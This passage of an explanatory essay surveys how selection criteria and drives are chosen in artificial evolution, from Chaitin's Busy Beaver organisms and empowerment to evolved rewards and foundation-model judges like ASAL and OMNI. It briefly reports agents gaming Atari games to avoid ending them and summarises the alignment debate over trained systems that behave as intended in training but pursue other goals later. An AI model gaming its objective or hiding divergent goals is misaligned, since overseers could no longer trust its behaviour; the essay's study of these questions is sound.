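The improvement over blind search depends on defining mutation very broadly, as any program that turns one organism into another. An n-bit mutation has probability 2^−n, so shorter mutations are more likely.

The proof uses a number called Ω, the probability that a program stops if coin tosses decide its bits. The organism contains an estimate of Ω. It runs all possible programs side by side until the total probability of those that have stopped reaches the estimate, then outputs how many have stopped. As the estimate gets closer to Ω from below, the organism runs longer and outputs a vastly larger number. If the estimate is above Ω, the organism runs forever.

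Mutation k adds 1/2^k to the estimate. Suppose Ω were 0.7 and the estimate started at 0. Adding 1/2 gives 0.5, which is low enough to keep. Adding 1/4 gives 0.75, which is too high, so evolution rejects that mutant. Adding 1/8 gives 0.625, then adding 1/16 gives 0.6875, and evolution keeps both. Each attempt halves the remaining uncertainty, so N attempts in the right order give about N correct binary digits.

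Mutations occur in random order, but mutation k occurs about once every k attempts, ignoring constants and a slowly growing factor. Getting mutations 1 through N in order therefore takes about 1 + 2 + … + N attempts, which grows like N². Other mutations in between do no harm because the organism's number never decreases.

Rejecting the bad mutants is difficult because no general method can distinguish a program that will never stop from one that is merely slow, as Alan Turing proved. Chaitin therefore assumes an oracle, an imaginary device that always gives the right answer. He uses it to discard organisms that would never stop and mutations that would run forever without producing an organism. He considers the first use acceptable but calls the second "questionable".

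A real simulator would have to stop programs after some time limit, so the score would have a maximum, and somebody would have to extend the limit whenever evolution approached that maximum. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017), which tests Chaitin's ideas on artificial and biological examples, also cites a proof that no decidable system with computable dynamics is open-ended under one formal definition.

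The evolving program's code stays the same, and only the estimate stored inside it changes. Chaitin acknowledges that the model can't show organisms acquiring more structure, and offers a second model in which they do. The organisms in the second model are programs in a simple language with loops, and the fitter one computes the faster-growing function. A program with one loop can double a number. A program with a loop inside a loop can compute powers of two, and each further level of nesting allows much faster growth.

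Chaitin proved that random mutation increases the depth of the loops without limit. The proof relies on a single mutation that measures the organism's current depth and replaces the organism with a ready-made program one level deeper. The organism therefore contributes only its depth to the improvement. Chaitin is uneasy about this kind of imbalance and suggests that future versions might have to limit the power of mutations.

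The Busy Beaver score is also hard to use as a universal criterion because it needs a numerical output, which a simulated bug doesn't produce. A designer would have to decide how to read a number from the bug's behaviour. Unlike the hash function, the score rewards a real ability, but only one.

The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* describes a related experiment that does run on a computer. The experiment evolves simple rules that grow patterns on a grid. The program accepts a mutation if the new pattern eventually dies out but lasts at least as long as the old one. Different runs reached lifetimes of 107, 162 and 723 steps, often with elaborate shapes. Progress was possible in almost every case, which suggests that such a score can guide evolution without an oracle, at least at this scale. Longer lifetimes would bring back the halting problem, because a pattern that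 outlasts the simulation might still die out later.

### Functional information

Biologists have also looked for a common unit that could measure any ability. In 2003 Jack Szostak proposed functional information, which measures how rare a given level of performance is among all possible configurations of a system. The formula is

I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

where E is the level of performance and F(E) is the fraction of configurations that do at least that well. If half of them do, the functional information is one bit, and if a quarter do, it is two bits.

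Mitchell's strings of eight bits make a convenient example, with the number of ones as the function. There are 256 possible strings:

| Ones required | Strings with at least that many | Functional information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 0 bits |
| 3 | 219 | 0.23 bits |
| 6 | 37 | 2.79 bits |
| 7 | 9 | 4.83 bits |
| 8 | 1 | 8 bits |

The same calculation works for molecules. An RNA strand of 10 units has about a million possible sequences, so its functional information can't exceed 20 bits for any function. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (Hazen, Griffin and colleagues, 2007) applied the measure to letter sequences, Avida genomes and RNA molecules.

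Wong, Cleland and colleagues, including the mineralogist Robert Hazen, proposed a law of nature based on this measure in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023). They claim that a system's functional information will increase if many of its configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. They mean the law to cover stars and minerals as well as life. For example, Earth has more than 5,900 known kinds of mineral, compared with about 20 in the oldest material in the cosmos, and they argue that selection for stability has operated on minerals throughout.

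Critics object that the law can't be tested (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Calculating functional information requires knowing how well every possible configuration performs, which Wong and colleagues concede isn't feasible for most complex systems. They do propose a test on Saturn's moon Titan. If graphene, a form of carbon, has formed on the surface, it could store hydrogen and help replenish the methane from which Titan's organic chemistry starts. NASA's Dragonfly mission could look for it. Finding graphene would fit the law but would not show whether functional information had increased. Root-Bernstein (2024) rejects the law's claim in the title of a letter to the journal that published the law, *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*.

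Functional information does not solve the problem of choosing a selection criterion, because someone has to choose the function first. An enzyme may have a lot of functional information for one reaction and almost none for every other. Once the function is fixed, ranking candidates by functional information gives the same order as ranking them by performance, because fewer candidates reach each higher level of performance. In the table, the string with the most ones also has the most bits of functional information.

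The common unit would help a designer who rewards many functions at once. Setting the rewards by rarity would be more general than using Avida's count of NANDs. But the designer would still have to list the functions and estimate how many possible programs perform each one.

The law also allows organisms to become simpler. Wong and colleagues accept that pressure for fast copying can shrink a genome and remove some of its functions, but say this can still increase functional information for the function under selection. Spiegelman's shrinking RNA is therefore compatible with the law. Functional information has a maximum for any fixed set of configurations, and it can rise past that maximum only if the set grows, as it does when Hash Chemistry's particles form larger groups.

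### Complexity and persistence

Other formulas measure the object itself, so they don't have to name a function. Algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A very short program can repeat "10" a thousand times, but *Zipf's law, unbounded complexity and open-ended evolution* (Corominas-Murtra, Seoane and Solé, 2016) explains that a string of coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself. Selecting for algorithmic complexity would therefore favour random strings.

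Assembly theory, which the chemist Leroy Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker helped develop, counts building steps instead. An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joins needed to make it from basic parts, when anything already built can be reused. The string ABABABAB takes three joins: A with B, then AB with AB, then ABAB with ABAB. A string of eight different letters takes seven. Hector Zenil and colleagues object that this is essentially a form of data compression.

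The index alone has the same weakness as algorithmic complexity, since the string with no repetition scores highest. Assembly theory therefore also counts copies, because chance is unlikely to produce the same complex object many times. A rule that rewarded many copies of hard-to-build objects might still favour long programs that only copy themselves. Adler points out that assembly theory measures how complex things are to construct and doesn't model selection in a population.

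Selection for persistence requires no score, because whatever lasts longest accumulates. Wong and colleagues treat it as the most basic kind of selection. A mineral persists if it resists decay, while a star or an organism persists only by continuing to use energy. Wong and colleagues also propose selection for systems that keep developing new functions, arguing that new abilities such as flight have often helped lineages survive. They acknowledge that some new functions may be neutral or even harmful to the system's stability.

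An inert object can last a very long time, so persistence doesn't require ability. Adler accepts that the simulation of long-lasting patterns doesn't demonstrate open-ended evolution, which Adler thinks would also require the patterns that last to change which new patterns can form and how long those survive.

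## What should drive agents that learn during their lifetime?

An organism that learns needs guidance while it is still alive, and its number of offspring provides almost none. It can't learn from a mistake that kills it, and by the time its offspring can be counted, it has already made most of its decisions. The count is also a single number for all those decisions, so it doesn't show which ones helped.

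Pooling the experience of a whole population doesn't help much. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) points out that natural populations are often very small compared with the number of possible behaviours, so they can try only a tiny fraction of them. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) considers giving a simulated animal a large reward for each surviving offspring. The animal is unlikely to earn this reward by chance, because it would first have to do many things that earn nothing, perhaps several times each.

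Animals rely on more immediate signals than survival. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the example of an animal that touches fire. It feels pain and moves away without working out that burns reduce its chances of survival. Pain stands in for the danger, and the animal can learn to avoid whatever causes pain.

A designer who wants agents to learn has to give them signals to learn from. Some researchers look for a single drive that would suit any agent, while others let selection shape the drives, as it did in animals.

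### Empowerment

The best-developed universal drive is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in *Empowerment* in 2005. They began with things that seem good for different creatures, such as sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person, all of which give their owner more options. Similarly, in the board game Othello, a player with more available moves, called mobility, is usually better off.

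Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as the amount of influence that an agent could have on its surroundings and could itself perceive. They borrowed the mathematics of communication, treating the agent's actions as a message and its later sensations as the received signal:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

where A is the agent's next n actions and S is its sensor reading afterwards. I(A; S) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the reading reveals about the actions. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing the actions, and engineers call it the channel capacity. Because of the maximum, empowerment depends on what the agent could do, whatever it actually does.

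If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can produce. Suppose an agent on a grid senses its position and can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. On open floor, its five actions lead to five different squares, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit walls and leave the agent in place, so it can reach only three squares and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

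| Steps ahead | Possible action sequences | Squares in reach, open floor | Empowerment | Squares in reach, corner | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 bits | 21 | 4.39 bits |

Unreliable actions lower empowerment. An agent that can only step left or right has one bit of empowerment if its steps always work. If one step in ten goes the wrong way, it has about 0.53 bits. If half its steps go the wrong way, it has none, because its final position does not depend on its choice.

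In a maze of 10 by 10 squares, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so an agent could reach between 11 and 46 squares in five steps. Squares with high empowerment also tended to be closer, on average, to the rest of the maze, although the calculation looked only five steps ahead. An agent that follows empowerment therefore moves out of dead ends towards central places without being told to.

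Empowerment depends on what an agent can perceive as well as what it can control. Salge and colleagues describe an agent on a grid with a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box and see it, empowerment is higher near the box, since two routes to the same square can leave the box in different places. If it can push the box but not see it, the box doesn't affect empowerment. If it can't push the box, empowerment is lower nearby because the box blocks some of its movements.

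### Evolving a body for control

Empowerment can also serve as a fitness function. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an infinite grid with a source whose signal fades with the square of the distance. The agent could stay put or move one square at a time. Its sensor had up to 20 sampling points within the surrounding 21-by-21 square and reported only which point had the strongest signal.

The program scored each sensor by the agent's four-step empowerment, minus a very small penalty for each sampling point. In every generation it kept the five best sensors and made mutated copies with points added or removed. It ran for 1,000 generations, at least ten times for each starting position.

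| Agent's position relative to the source | Empowerment with the best sensor |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4.32 bits |
| (10, 0) | 4.32 bits |
| (10, 10) | 3.91 bits |
| (20, 0) | 3.25 bits |
| (20, 10) | 2.86 bits |
| (20, 20) | 2.81 bits |

A sensor with 20 points can give at most 20 different readings, or 4.32 bits, so the first two sensors reached the limit. Near the source, the evolved points formed a cluster from which the agent could tell roughly where it was relative to the source. Farther away, they indicated only the direction of the source. The same score favoured a different kind of sense in each place, and the designers had not specified either.

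They then fixed the sensor and evolved the actions. Near the source, four possible moves were enough to reach the sensor's limit of 4 bits. Many different sets of moves did equally well, so selection had much less effect on the agent's actions than on its senses.

Klyubin and colleagues suspect that natural evolution also tends to increase empowerment. Salge and colleagues propose testing this by evolving agents for some other purpose and checking whether their empowerment rises anyway. They acknowledge that existing work is not conclusive.

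### Where empowerment falls short

Empowerment comes closer to a universal criterion than most hand-written scores. It applies to any agent with actions and sensations, and the formula stays the same if the agent evolves new limbs or eyes. It is less clear how to apply it to a short self-copying program, because someone would first have to decide what counts as a sensation.

The designer also has to choose how many steps ahead the agent looks. An agent that looks one step ahead can't tell a closed room from an open field unless it is next to a wall. Looking further ahead quickly requires more computation, since five actions give nearly 10 million possible ten-step sequences. It can also make the measure useless. In the 10 by 10 maze, an agent that looked 100 steps ahead could reach every square from every other, so its empowerment would be log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere. Salge and colleagues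 call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent with unlimited power has no reason to prefer any state over another.

Empowerment also has a serious loophole. An agent that could sense all its past actions could tell all its action sequences apart, so its empowerment would reach the maximum whatever effect it had on the world. Evolution could therefore raise the score just by adding a memory of past actions. A penalty for sensors would reduce this advantage, but somebody would have to decide how large the penalty should be.

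Empowerment does not measure usefulness either. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an animal that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not they helped the animal survive. An agent that follows empowerment also won't go to a place with few options to get something useful.

One agent can sometimes gain empowerment only by reducing another's. Even so, structured groups evolved among agents that could sense only how crowded each direction was. An agent alone in empty space can't change anything it senses, and an agent in a dense crowd can't move, so empowerment is highest in between.

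A related drive is predictive information, the mutual information between an agent's past and future sensations. It is zero if the agent always senses the same thing, because there is nothing to predict, and zero if the agent senses random noise, because the past doesn't help predict the future. If its sensations go through eight values in a fixed order, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the cycle, the past reveals which value comes next, giving 3 bits of predictive information. The drive therefore favours behaviour that is varied but predictable. It also doesn't distinguish useful behaviour from useless behaviour, since a pointless cycle of a million steps would score about 20 bits.

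In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues suggest that a universal drive could guide an organism where more specific drives have not yet evolved, and that evolution might later turn the useful parts into specialised drives.

### Letting selection shape the drive

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) gave each simulated agent an action neural network that selected its behavior and an evaluation neural network that rated its situation. Each agent inherited the initial weights of both. During the agent's life, learning adjusted the action network using ratings from the evaluation network, which stayed fixed.

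An agent whose evaluation network rated being near food highly would learn to stay near food, even in a place that none of its ancestors had seen, while one whose network rated starving highly would learn to starve and leave no offspring. Selection therefore acted on the agents' preferences, and each agent learned for itself how to satisfy them. Populations with both evolution and learning survived better than populations with only one of them.

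Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a definition. Their optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness when an agent spends its life learning to maximise it. In symbols,

R* = the reward function R that maximises the average of F(h)

where h is the life history that results from learning with R, and F is the fitness of that history. In this invented example, an agent's fitness is the number of meals it eats in its lifetime, and it can't eat while thirsty:

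| The agent gets a reward for | What happens | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| Eating | It discovers late, by luck, that it has to drink first | 20 |
| Eating, and a little for drinking | It learns early to drink and then eat | 60 |
| Eating, and as much for drinking | It spends most of its life at the water | 5 |

The best of the three rewards includes drinking, although drinking adds nothing to fitness by itself. Rewarding it helps because the agent's life is short. An agent that could practise forever would eventually do well if it were rewarded only for eating.

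Singh and colleagues tried many candidate rewards in a world with hunger and thirst. Agents that learned from the best of these rewards became fitter than agents rewarded for fitness itself. Barto (2010) describes a faster method than trying candidates one by one. It calculates how a small change in the reward function would affect fitness, then adjusts the function to increase fitness. Starting from a random reward function, the method found good ones in three simple test worlds.

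These methods compare rewards using a fitness measure, so the designer still has to choose that measure. They also face a second problem, which Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) point out in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*. When many agents learn at once, no single reward function stays optimal, because each agent's fitness depends on what the others have learned.

### A reward for copies of genes

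Abrantes and colleagues propose a reward that doesn't go out of date because it measures reproductive success directly. At every time step, an agent receives the sum, over all living agents including itself, of the fraction of genes each shares with it. An agent with one living child that shares half its genes gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 per step if no other living agent shares any.

When the agent dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that will exist afterwards, with later copies counting for less. For example, if each step counts for 90% of the one before and a child with half the agent's genes lives for ten more steps, the final reward is about 3.3. The agent therefore has an incentive to help its family survive after its death. To avoid simulating the future, the program estimates the final reward from the rewards the surviving relatives expect.

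They tested the reward on a grid where agents need one unit of food per step to survive. An agent can attack a neighbour and take half of a dead victim's food. Agents with enough food produce identical offspring. The five founders have different genotypes, each with its own neural network.

The agents went through four stages during training:

1. They learned to gather food and to attack any agent they met.
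2. They gathered enough food to reproduce. Families became crowded, and violence within families rose to its highest level.
3. They learned to recognise relatives and spare them, and the average lifespan rose to its highest level.
4. Old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them. The population grew, although lives became shorter.

The last stage looks shocking, but it follows from the reward, because food stored by an infertile agent produces no more copies of the agent's genes.

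Abrantes and colleagues also compared their method with CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary algorithm that tries random variations of a neural network and moves towards those that score well. Agents from their method formed a larger population and lived longer than those from CMA-ES. When they put the two best families from each method in one world, the CMA-ES families quickly died out. The comparison is a little unfair, because CMA-ES was not designed for worlds in which the other agents keep changing.

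In a second version, agents had 32 genes and needed a partner to reproduce. They learned to gather in one part of the map when they were fertile, which made partners easier to find.

This reward applies to any agent with genes, but no organism could calculate it. An animal doesn't know how many copies of its genes exist, let alone how many will exist after its death. Abrantes and colleagues say that the reward is "given by God" and is possible only in a simulation. The genotypes in their first world never mutate, so the reward replaced evolution there rather than guiding it. Like natural selection, the reward favours whatever leaves more copies, however simple it is.

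### Coins

Bailey lets the rewards change as the population reproduces. Spherical creatures called Ents live in a simulated 3D world, where they eat plants, mate and die. They learn from a reward with seven weighted parts, for food, offspring, pain and four kinds of goods that they can collect or exchange. Bailey chose the starting weights by hand, including 1 for offspring, 0.3 for food and 0.3 for picking up a coin.

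The weights change at birth. A mother compares the reward she has collected from each part with the amount she inherited as normal for her age. If she has collected more coins than expected, her child inherits a slightly higher weight for coins and a higher expectation. If she has collected fewer, the child inherits a slightly lower weight and a lower expectation. The pain weight stays fixed as a reference for the others.

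This pushes children to behave like their mothers, whether the mothers' habits are useful or harmful. It improves the population only because mothers with useful habits have more children. Unlike in ordinary genetic inheritance, what a mother experiences changes what her children inherit.

The coins are useless. They cost time that an Ent could spend eating or mating. At 30 coins or fewer every ten seconds, populations survived, but at 50 or more they always died out. Bailey then started with 10 coins and raised the supply steadily, at two speeds, to see which populations could cope:

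| What could change during the run | Populations surviving a slow rise | Populations surviving a fast rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Body genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour, through learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and body genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Behaviour, rewards and body genes | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning with fixed rewards delayed the collapse by more than half but never prevented it. In principle, Ents could have earned more reward by ignoring some coins and living longer, but they didn't discover this in time. When the rewards could change, the weight for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03. Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer neglected food or mates for them.

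The last row is harder to explain. Bailey suggests that harmful variations in the body genes weakened the population before the rewards had adjusted. In the slow version, the Ents evolved small bodies and short lives, and became numerous enough to collect nearly all the coins without dying out.

Bailey also turned the coins into "vitamins", which gave energy and made reproduction more likely. The weight for picking them up rose to its maximum of 1 and the weight for food fell. This happened even when the Ents had never seen a vitamin and its weight started near zero, but they ignored ordinary coins introduced in the same way.

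The method still relies on the designer to list everything an Ent could find rewarding. A weight can rise from zero, but the program cannot add an eighth part to the reward. Bailey discusses a mechanism that would recognise new kinds of rewarding things but leaves it for future work.

### Survival alone

A designer can also leave out the drive and let survival select the agents' neural networks directly. In *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) did this with standard test problems. Organisms occupied a row of cells, and at each time step every organism had some chance of putting a mutated copy of itself in an empty neighbouring cell, so those that lived longer left more copies.

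In the simplest test, an organism died if it let a pole on a moving cart fall over. The first 200 organisms lasted about 100 time steps on average. After around 300 had lived, one appeared that could balance the pole indefinitely, and its descendants soon filled the row. No organism died after that, so evolution stopped because there were no empty cells for new copies.

Survival also turned out to be a different goal from winning. In versions of old Atari games, organisms evolved to keep the game going:

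- In Pong, an organism found a position from which the computer's paddle returned the ball to the same spot forever.
- In Space Invaders, an organism shot every alien except the last, because the game ended when none were left, and then dodged its fire.
- In Boxing, organisms stayed ahead but avoided reaching 100 points, which would have ended the match early.

These tricks are sensible ways to survive in worlds where winning kills the organism. Schmidgall and Hays found fewer of them when organisms had to keep gaining energy, for example by running forward.

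Larry Yaeger built PolyWorld, a simulated world, at Apple in the early 1990s. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes organisms that see through a small rendered image of their surroundings. Their genes determine their size, strength, lifespan and the layout of their neural networks. They can eat, mate, fight, move and turn. Everything they do uses energy, and they become food when they die.

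Organisms in PolyWorld learn during their lives without any reward. They use Hebbian learning, in which a connection changes according to how active the neurons at its two ends are. Selection determines which networks and learning rates persist, so the designer does not have to specify a drive.

But PolyWorld relies on more than survival at first. Until a population can sustain itself, the program scores organisms for eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy in reserve, and it breeds the highest scorers when numbers fall too low. Once births keep up with deaths, it stops using the score. Some populations were self-sustaining without the score, while others never reached that point.

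Yaeger named several ways of life that evolved repeatedly. "Frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate, which was enough in a world without edges. "Indolent cannibals" stayed near their parents and offspring, mating with them, killing them and eating them. They were most common before Yaeger made parents lose the energy they gave their offspring. Until then, offspring had been a free source of food. "Edge runners" circled the border of the world, where they met mates and found the bodies of other runners.

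Later organisms sped up when they saw something, ran away from attackers or fought back. In one recent simulation, some circled food while eating and others followed one another in small swarms. Yaeger judged these behaviours by eye, had not analysed the networks behind them, and reported only on populations that sustained themselves. The improvements also came partly from Yaeger's repeated changes to the program. The circling and following never appeared with an older neural network design.

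Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) wanted the agents in *JaxLife* to be able to develop technology and culture, so they skipped the evolution of bodies and basic senses. Agents eat, move, exchange messages and change the land, and can reproduce when they have enough energy. An offspring gets a slightly altered copy of its parent's neural network. The network doesn't change during life, but it has a memory, so an agent can respond differently to the same situation later.

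The world also contains robots, which use no energy and don't reproduce. Agents program them by sending messages. Lu and colleagues proved that the robots could carry out any computation, given unlimited space, by arranging a row of them to run a simple rule already known to have this ability. They also wrote programs by hand that made robots fertilise land or carry agents.

The evolved behaviour was much simpler. With 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents made diagonal strips of fertile land and travelled along them. The robots moved along the same strips and helped raise food production. Agents also became more sensitive to messages over time. The strips later collapsed and energy use fell.

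Larger populations were less stable. With 256 agents, energy use rose and fell sharply as they exhausted their main source of food, and messages had almost no influence on behaviour. With 32 agents, no large-scale patterns appeared. Lu and colleagues also note that results can vary greatly with the starting conditions. The world was expressive enough for farming, but the agents did not particularly need to do anything more elaborate with the robots to survive.

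### When drives and fitness come apart

A drive that once served fitness can stop doing so without changing. Bailey's Ents wanted coins just as much whether there were 10 or 50, but only the larger number was fatal. Similarly, a taste for sweetness helped our ancestors find energy when it was scarce, but now contributes to obesity and diabetes. People also enjoy sex while using contraception, which prevents reproduction.

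AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, often cite human evolution. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues compared natural selection with the training of a neural network. Selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but it produced people who mostly want other things, such as food, friendship and status. Training favours networks that score well, but it might produce a system that wants something else. Such a system could behave as intended during training and go wrong in new circumstances. Eliezer Yudkowsky stresses that people came to want other things even though reproduction is a simple criterion and selection applied it for a very long time.

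Critics reply that the two processes are too different to compare. Quintin Pope argues that evolution could alter only the genome, which sets up the brain's learning process and some crude reward signals, and had no way to correct a particular person's thoughts. Training adjusts the connections in the network directly, and developers can examine the results and train again. Pope considers the human brain's reward system a better comparison. People generally come to value many of the things it rewards.

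Jacob Cannell questions whether evolution failed. There are more than eight billion humans, far more than any other ape, so by the standard of reproduction our drives have worked very well. Defenders of the comparison answer that reliable contraception is recent and that birth rates have fallen below replacement level in many countries. They expect the gap between our drives and reproduction to widen as people gain more control over their surroundings.

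Another objection is that evolution never tried to give anyone fitness as a goal. Fitness is a measure of which types spread, as Matthen and Ariew argued. This is a fair correction to loose language, but a designer does have a goal and can still select for one thing and get an organism that wants another. I think the human case shows that this can happen, but a single example can't show how likely it is in a very different process.

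In artificial evolution, much depends on how fast the environment changes compared with the drives. Bailey tested this by making coins poisonous, so that each one took energy and made reproduction less likely. With a weak poison and a slow rise in the coin supply, 9 of 12 populations survived, and the reward weight for picking up coins fell almost to zero. With a stronger poison and a faster rise, all 12 populations died out before their rewards had changed enough to save them.

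## Can an AI model judge which creatures are interesting?

People can often tell an interesting creature from a dull one at a glance, but nobody has found a formula for this judgement. Picbreeder relied on its visitors to make it, and Krcah needed human judgement to recognise that his "jumping" creatures weren't really jumping. People are too slow and tire too quickly to judge millions of candidates, so some researchers want to use a foundation model instead. This is a large neural network trained on very broad data, usually text and images from the internet. People tend to write about what interests them, so a network trained on enough of their writing may pick up some of their sense of what is interesting.

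### Searching for worlds with an image model

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced a method of this kind, called ASAL, in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*. ASAL searches through the possible rules and starting conditions of simulations, and selects whole simulations rather than creatures within them. It evaluates them mainly with CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns any picture or phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A picture of a dog and the words "a dog" have similar embeddings. A single number measures how similar two embeddings are, and it equals 1 when they are identical.

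ASAL offers three kinds of search:

1. The researcher types a phrase, and ASAL looks for a simulation whose frames match it.
2. ASAL looks for a simulation that keeps changing.
3. ASAL looks for a set of simulations that differ from one another as much as possible.

The search for constant change comes closest to a universal criterion, because nobody has to name a goal. In symbols,

θ* = the simulation θ that minimises the average over T of [max over T′ < T of ⟨e(T), e(T′)⟩]

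where e(T) is CLIP's embedding of the frame at time T, T′ is any earlier time and ⟨ , ⟩ is the similarity. For each frame, the program finds the most similar earlier frame, then averages these similarities over the run. This is a form of novelty search in which CLIP supplies the behaviour description.

In this invented example, each simulation has four frames, and the table gives each frame's similarity to its closest predecessor:

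| Simulation | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinks between two pictures | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Changes slowly and never returns | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The blinking simulation changes more from one frame to the next, but it soon repeats itself, so the slow one wins.

Kumar and colleagues tried the searches on five types of simulation:

| Type | How it works | Search | Result |
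|---|---|---|---|
| Boids | Bird-like points steer by their neighbours | Phrase, varied set | Flocking, and also snaking and circling |
| Particle Life | Particles of several kinds attract or repel one another | Phrase, varied set | "A caterpillar", but only with at least 1,000 particles |
| Lenia | A smooth version of the Game of Life | Phrase, varied set | New forms that resemble cells and bacteria |
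| Neural cellular automata | A neural network updates each cell of a grid | Sequence of phrases | "One cell", then "two cells", gave a pattern that divides |
| Life-like cellular automata | Cells live or die according to their neighbours | Constant change | Conway's Game of Life ranked in the top 5% |

In a Life-like automaton, a cell's next state depends on whether it is alive now and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. That makes 18 cases with two possible outcomes each, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible rules. Kumar and colleagues scored all of them over 2,048 time steps. The best-scoring rules neither settled down nor exploded into disorder. The Game of Life, which is famous for the variety it produces, ranked in the top 5%. This is some evidence that the score measures what it should, although the top 5% includes about 13,000 rules.

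They ran the search for constant change only on this type. Preliminary experiments had suggested that novelty is hard to sustain in Lenia and Boids, and they suspected that neural automata are so flexible that the search would find nothing meaningful.

The score can't stay good forever, either. CLIP's lists have a fixed length, and the similarity measure depends only on their direction, so only a finite number of embeddings can all differ from one another by a given amount. Over an endless run, every simulation's average would approach 1. That finite number is enormous, so the limit may not matter in practice.

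Using a model mattered more than which model it was. When Kumar and colleagues replaced CLIP with DINOv2, a network trained only on images, the varied sets looked almost as good to them. When they compared raw pixels instead, the sets were clearly worse.

### Letting a model choose the next target

In ASAL's first kind of search, a person has to write the target phrases. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) gives this job to a second model, in a method called ASAL++. A run starts with a human phrase such as "a microbe", and ASAL searches Lenia for a matching simulation. Gemma 3, a small Google model that accepts video as well as text, then receives a video of the result and is prompted to propose a new, significantly different target that leads to lifelike behaviour. ASAL searches for the new target starting from the simulation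 it has already found, and the cycle repeats for eight rounds.

Baid and colleagues tried nine starting phrases and two versions of the method. They measured novelty as one minus the similarity between a frame and its closest predecessor, so higher is better. When each round aimed only at the latest phrase, the average score was 0.052. Scores rose by 0.009 on average from the first round to the last, with gains for seven of the nine phrases. When each round had to match the whole sequence of phrases in order, the gain was 0.002, too small to distinguish from zero, but the sequences were easier to follow. One went from a microbe to clusters of microbes and then to clusters that moved.

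Gemma's proposals soon became narrow. A run that started from "a pepperoni pizza" produced "pulsating bioluminescence", and one that started from "a flower" produced "fragment" four times in a row. Baid and colleagues suspect that Gemma's training data link pictures like Lenia's with biology.

### Which tasks are interestingly new?

Language models can judge tasks as well as pictures. A reinforcement learning agent needs tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, and one common method picks those on which its success rate is changing fastest. But the agent can keep improving indefinitely at trivial variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four.

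In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 a list of the tasks an agent already did well and asked which others people would find interesting to learn next. If GPT-3 did not pick a task, the program multiplied the agent's chance of practising it by 0.001.

They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 tasks they considered interesting, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

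| How the program chose tasks | Tasks learned, of 105 possible | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's judgement | 82 | 14 |

GPT-3's choices worked almost as well as a perfect list. But the researchers had decided beforehand which tasks were boring, and most of those were numerical repeats. The experiment therefore shows that a model can detect near-duplicates, which hand-written measures of novelty often miss. It is weaker evidence that a model can identify a stepping stone whose value nobody knows yet.

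In a second test, set in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks itself. The agent learned 13 of them, compared with 2 when the program added random tasks. Most of the random tasks were too difficult, so part of the gain probably came from GPT-4's tasks being easier rather than more interesting.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) also has the model write the worlds. The model is given a few earlier tasks that the agent mastered or failed, describes a new one, and writes code for the surroundings, the reward and a test of success. In a separate query, the model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the task is discarded if the model judges it uninteresting. Otherwise, a simulated robot trains on it, starting from a neural network that solved a similar task. Unlike POET, whose reward never changed, OMNI-EPIC has a new reward for each task.

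In one run, the robot mastered 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected another task. The robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps, then one with moving segments, then one with both. After it failed to push a box on a moving platform, later platform tasks had no boxes. Fifty people compared the robot's behaviour with the tasks and agreed with the program only 72.7% of the time on whether the robot had succeeded.

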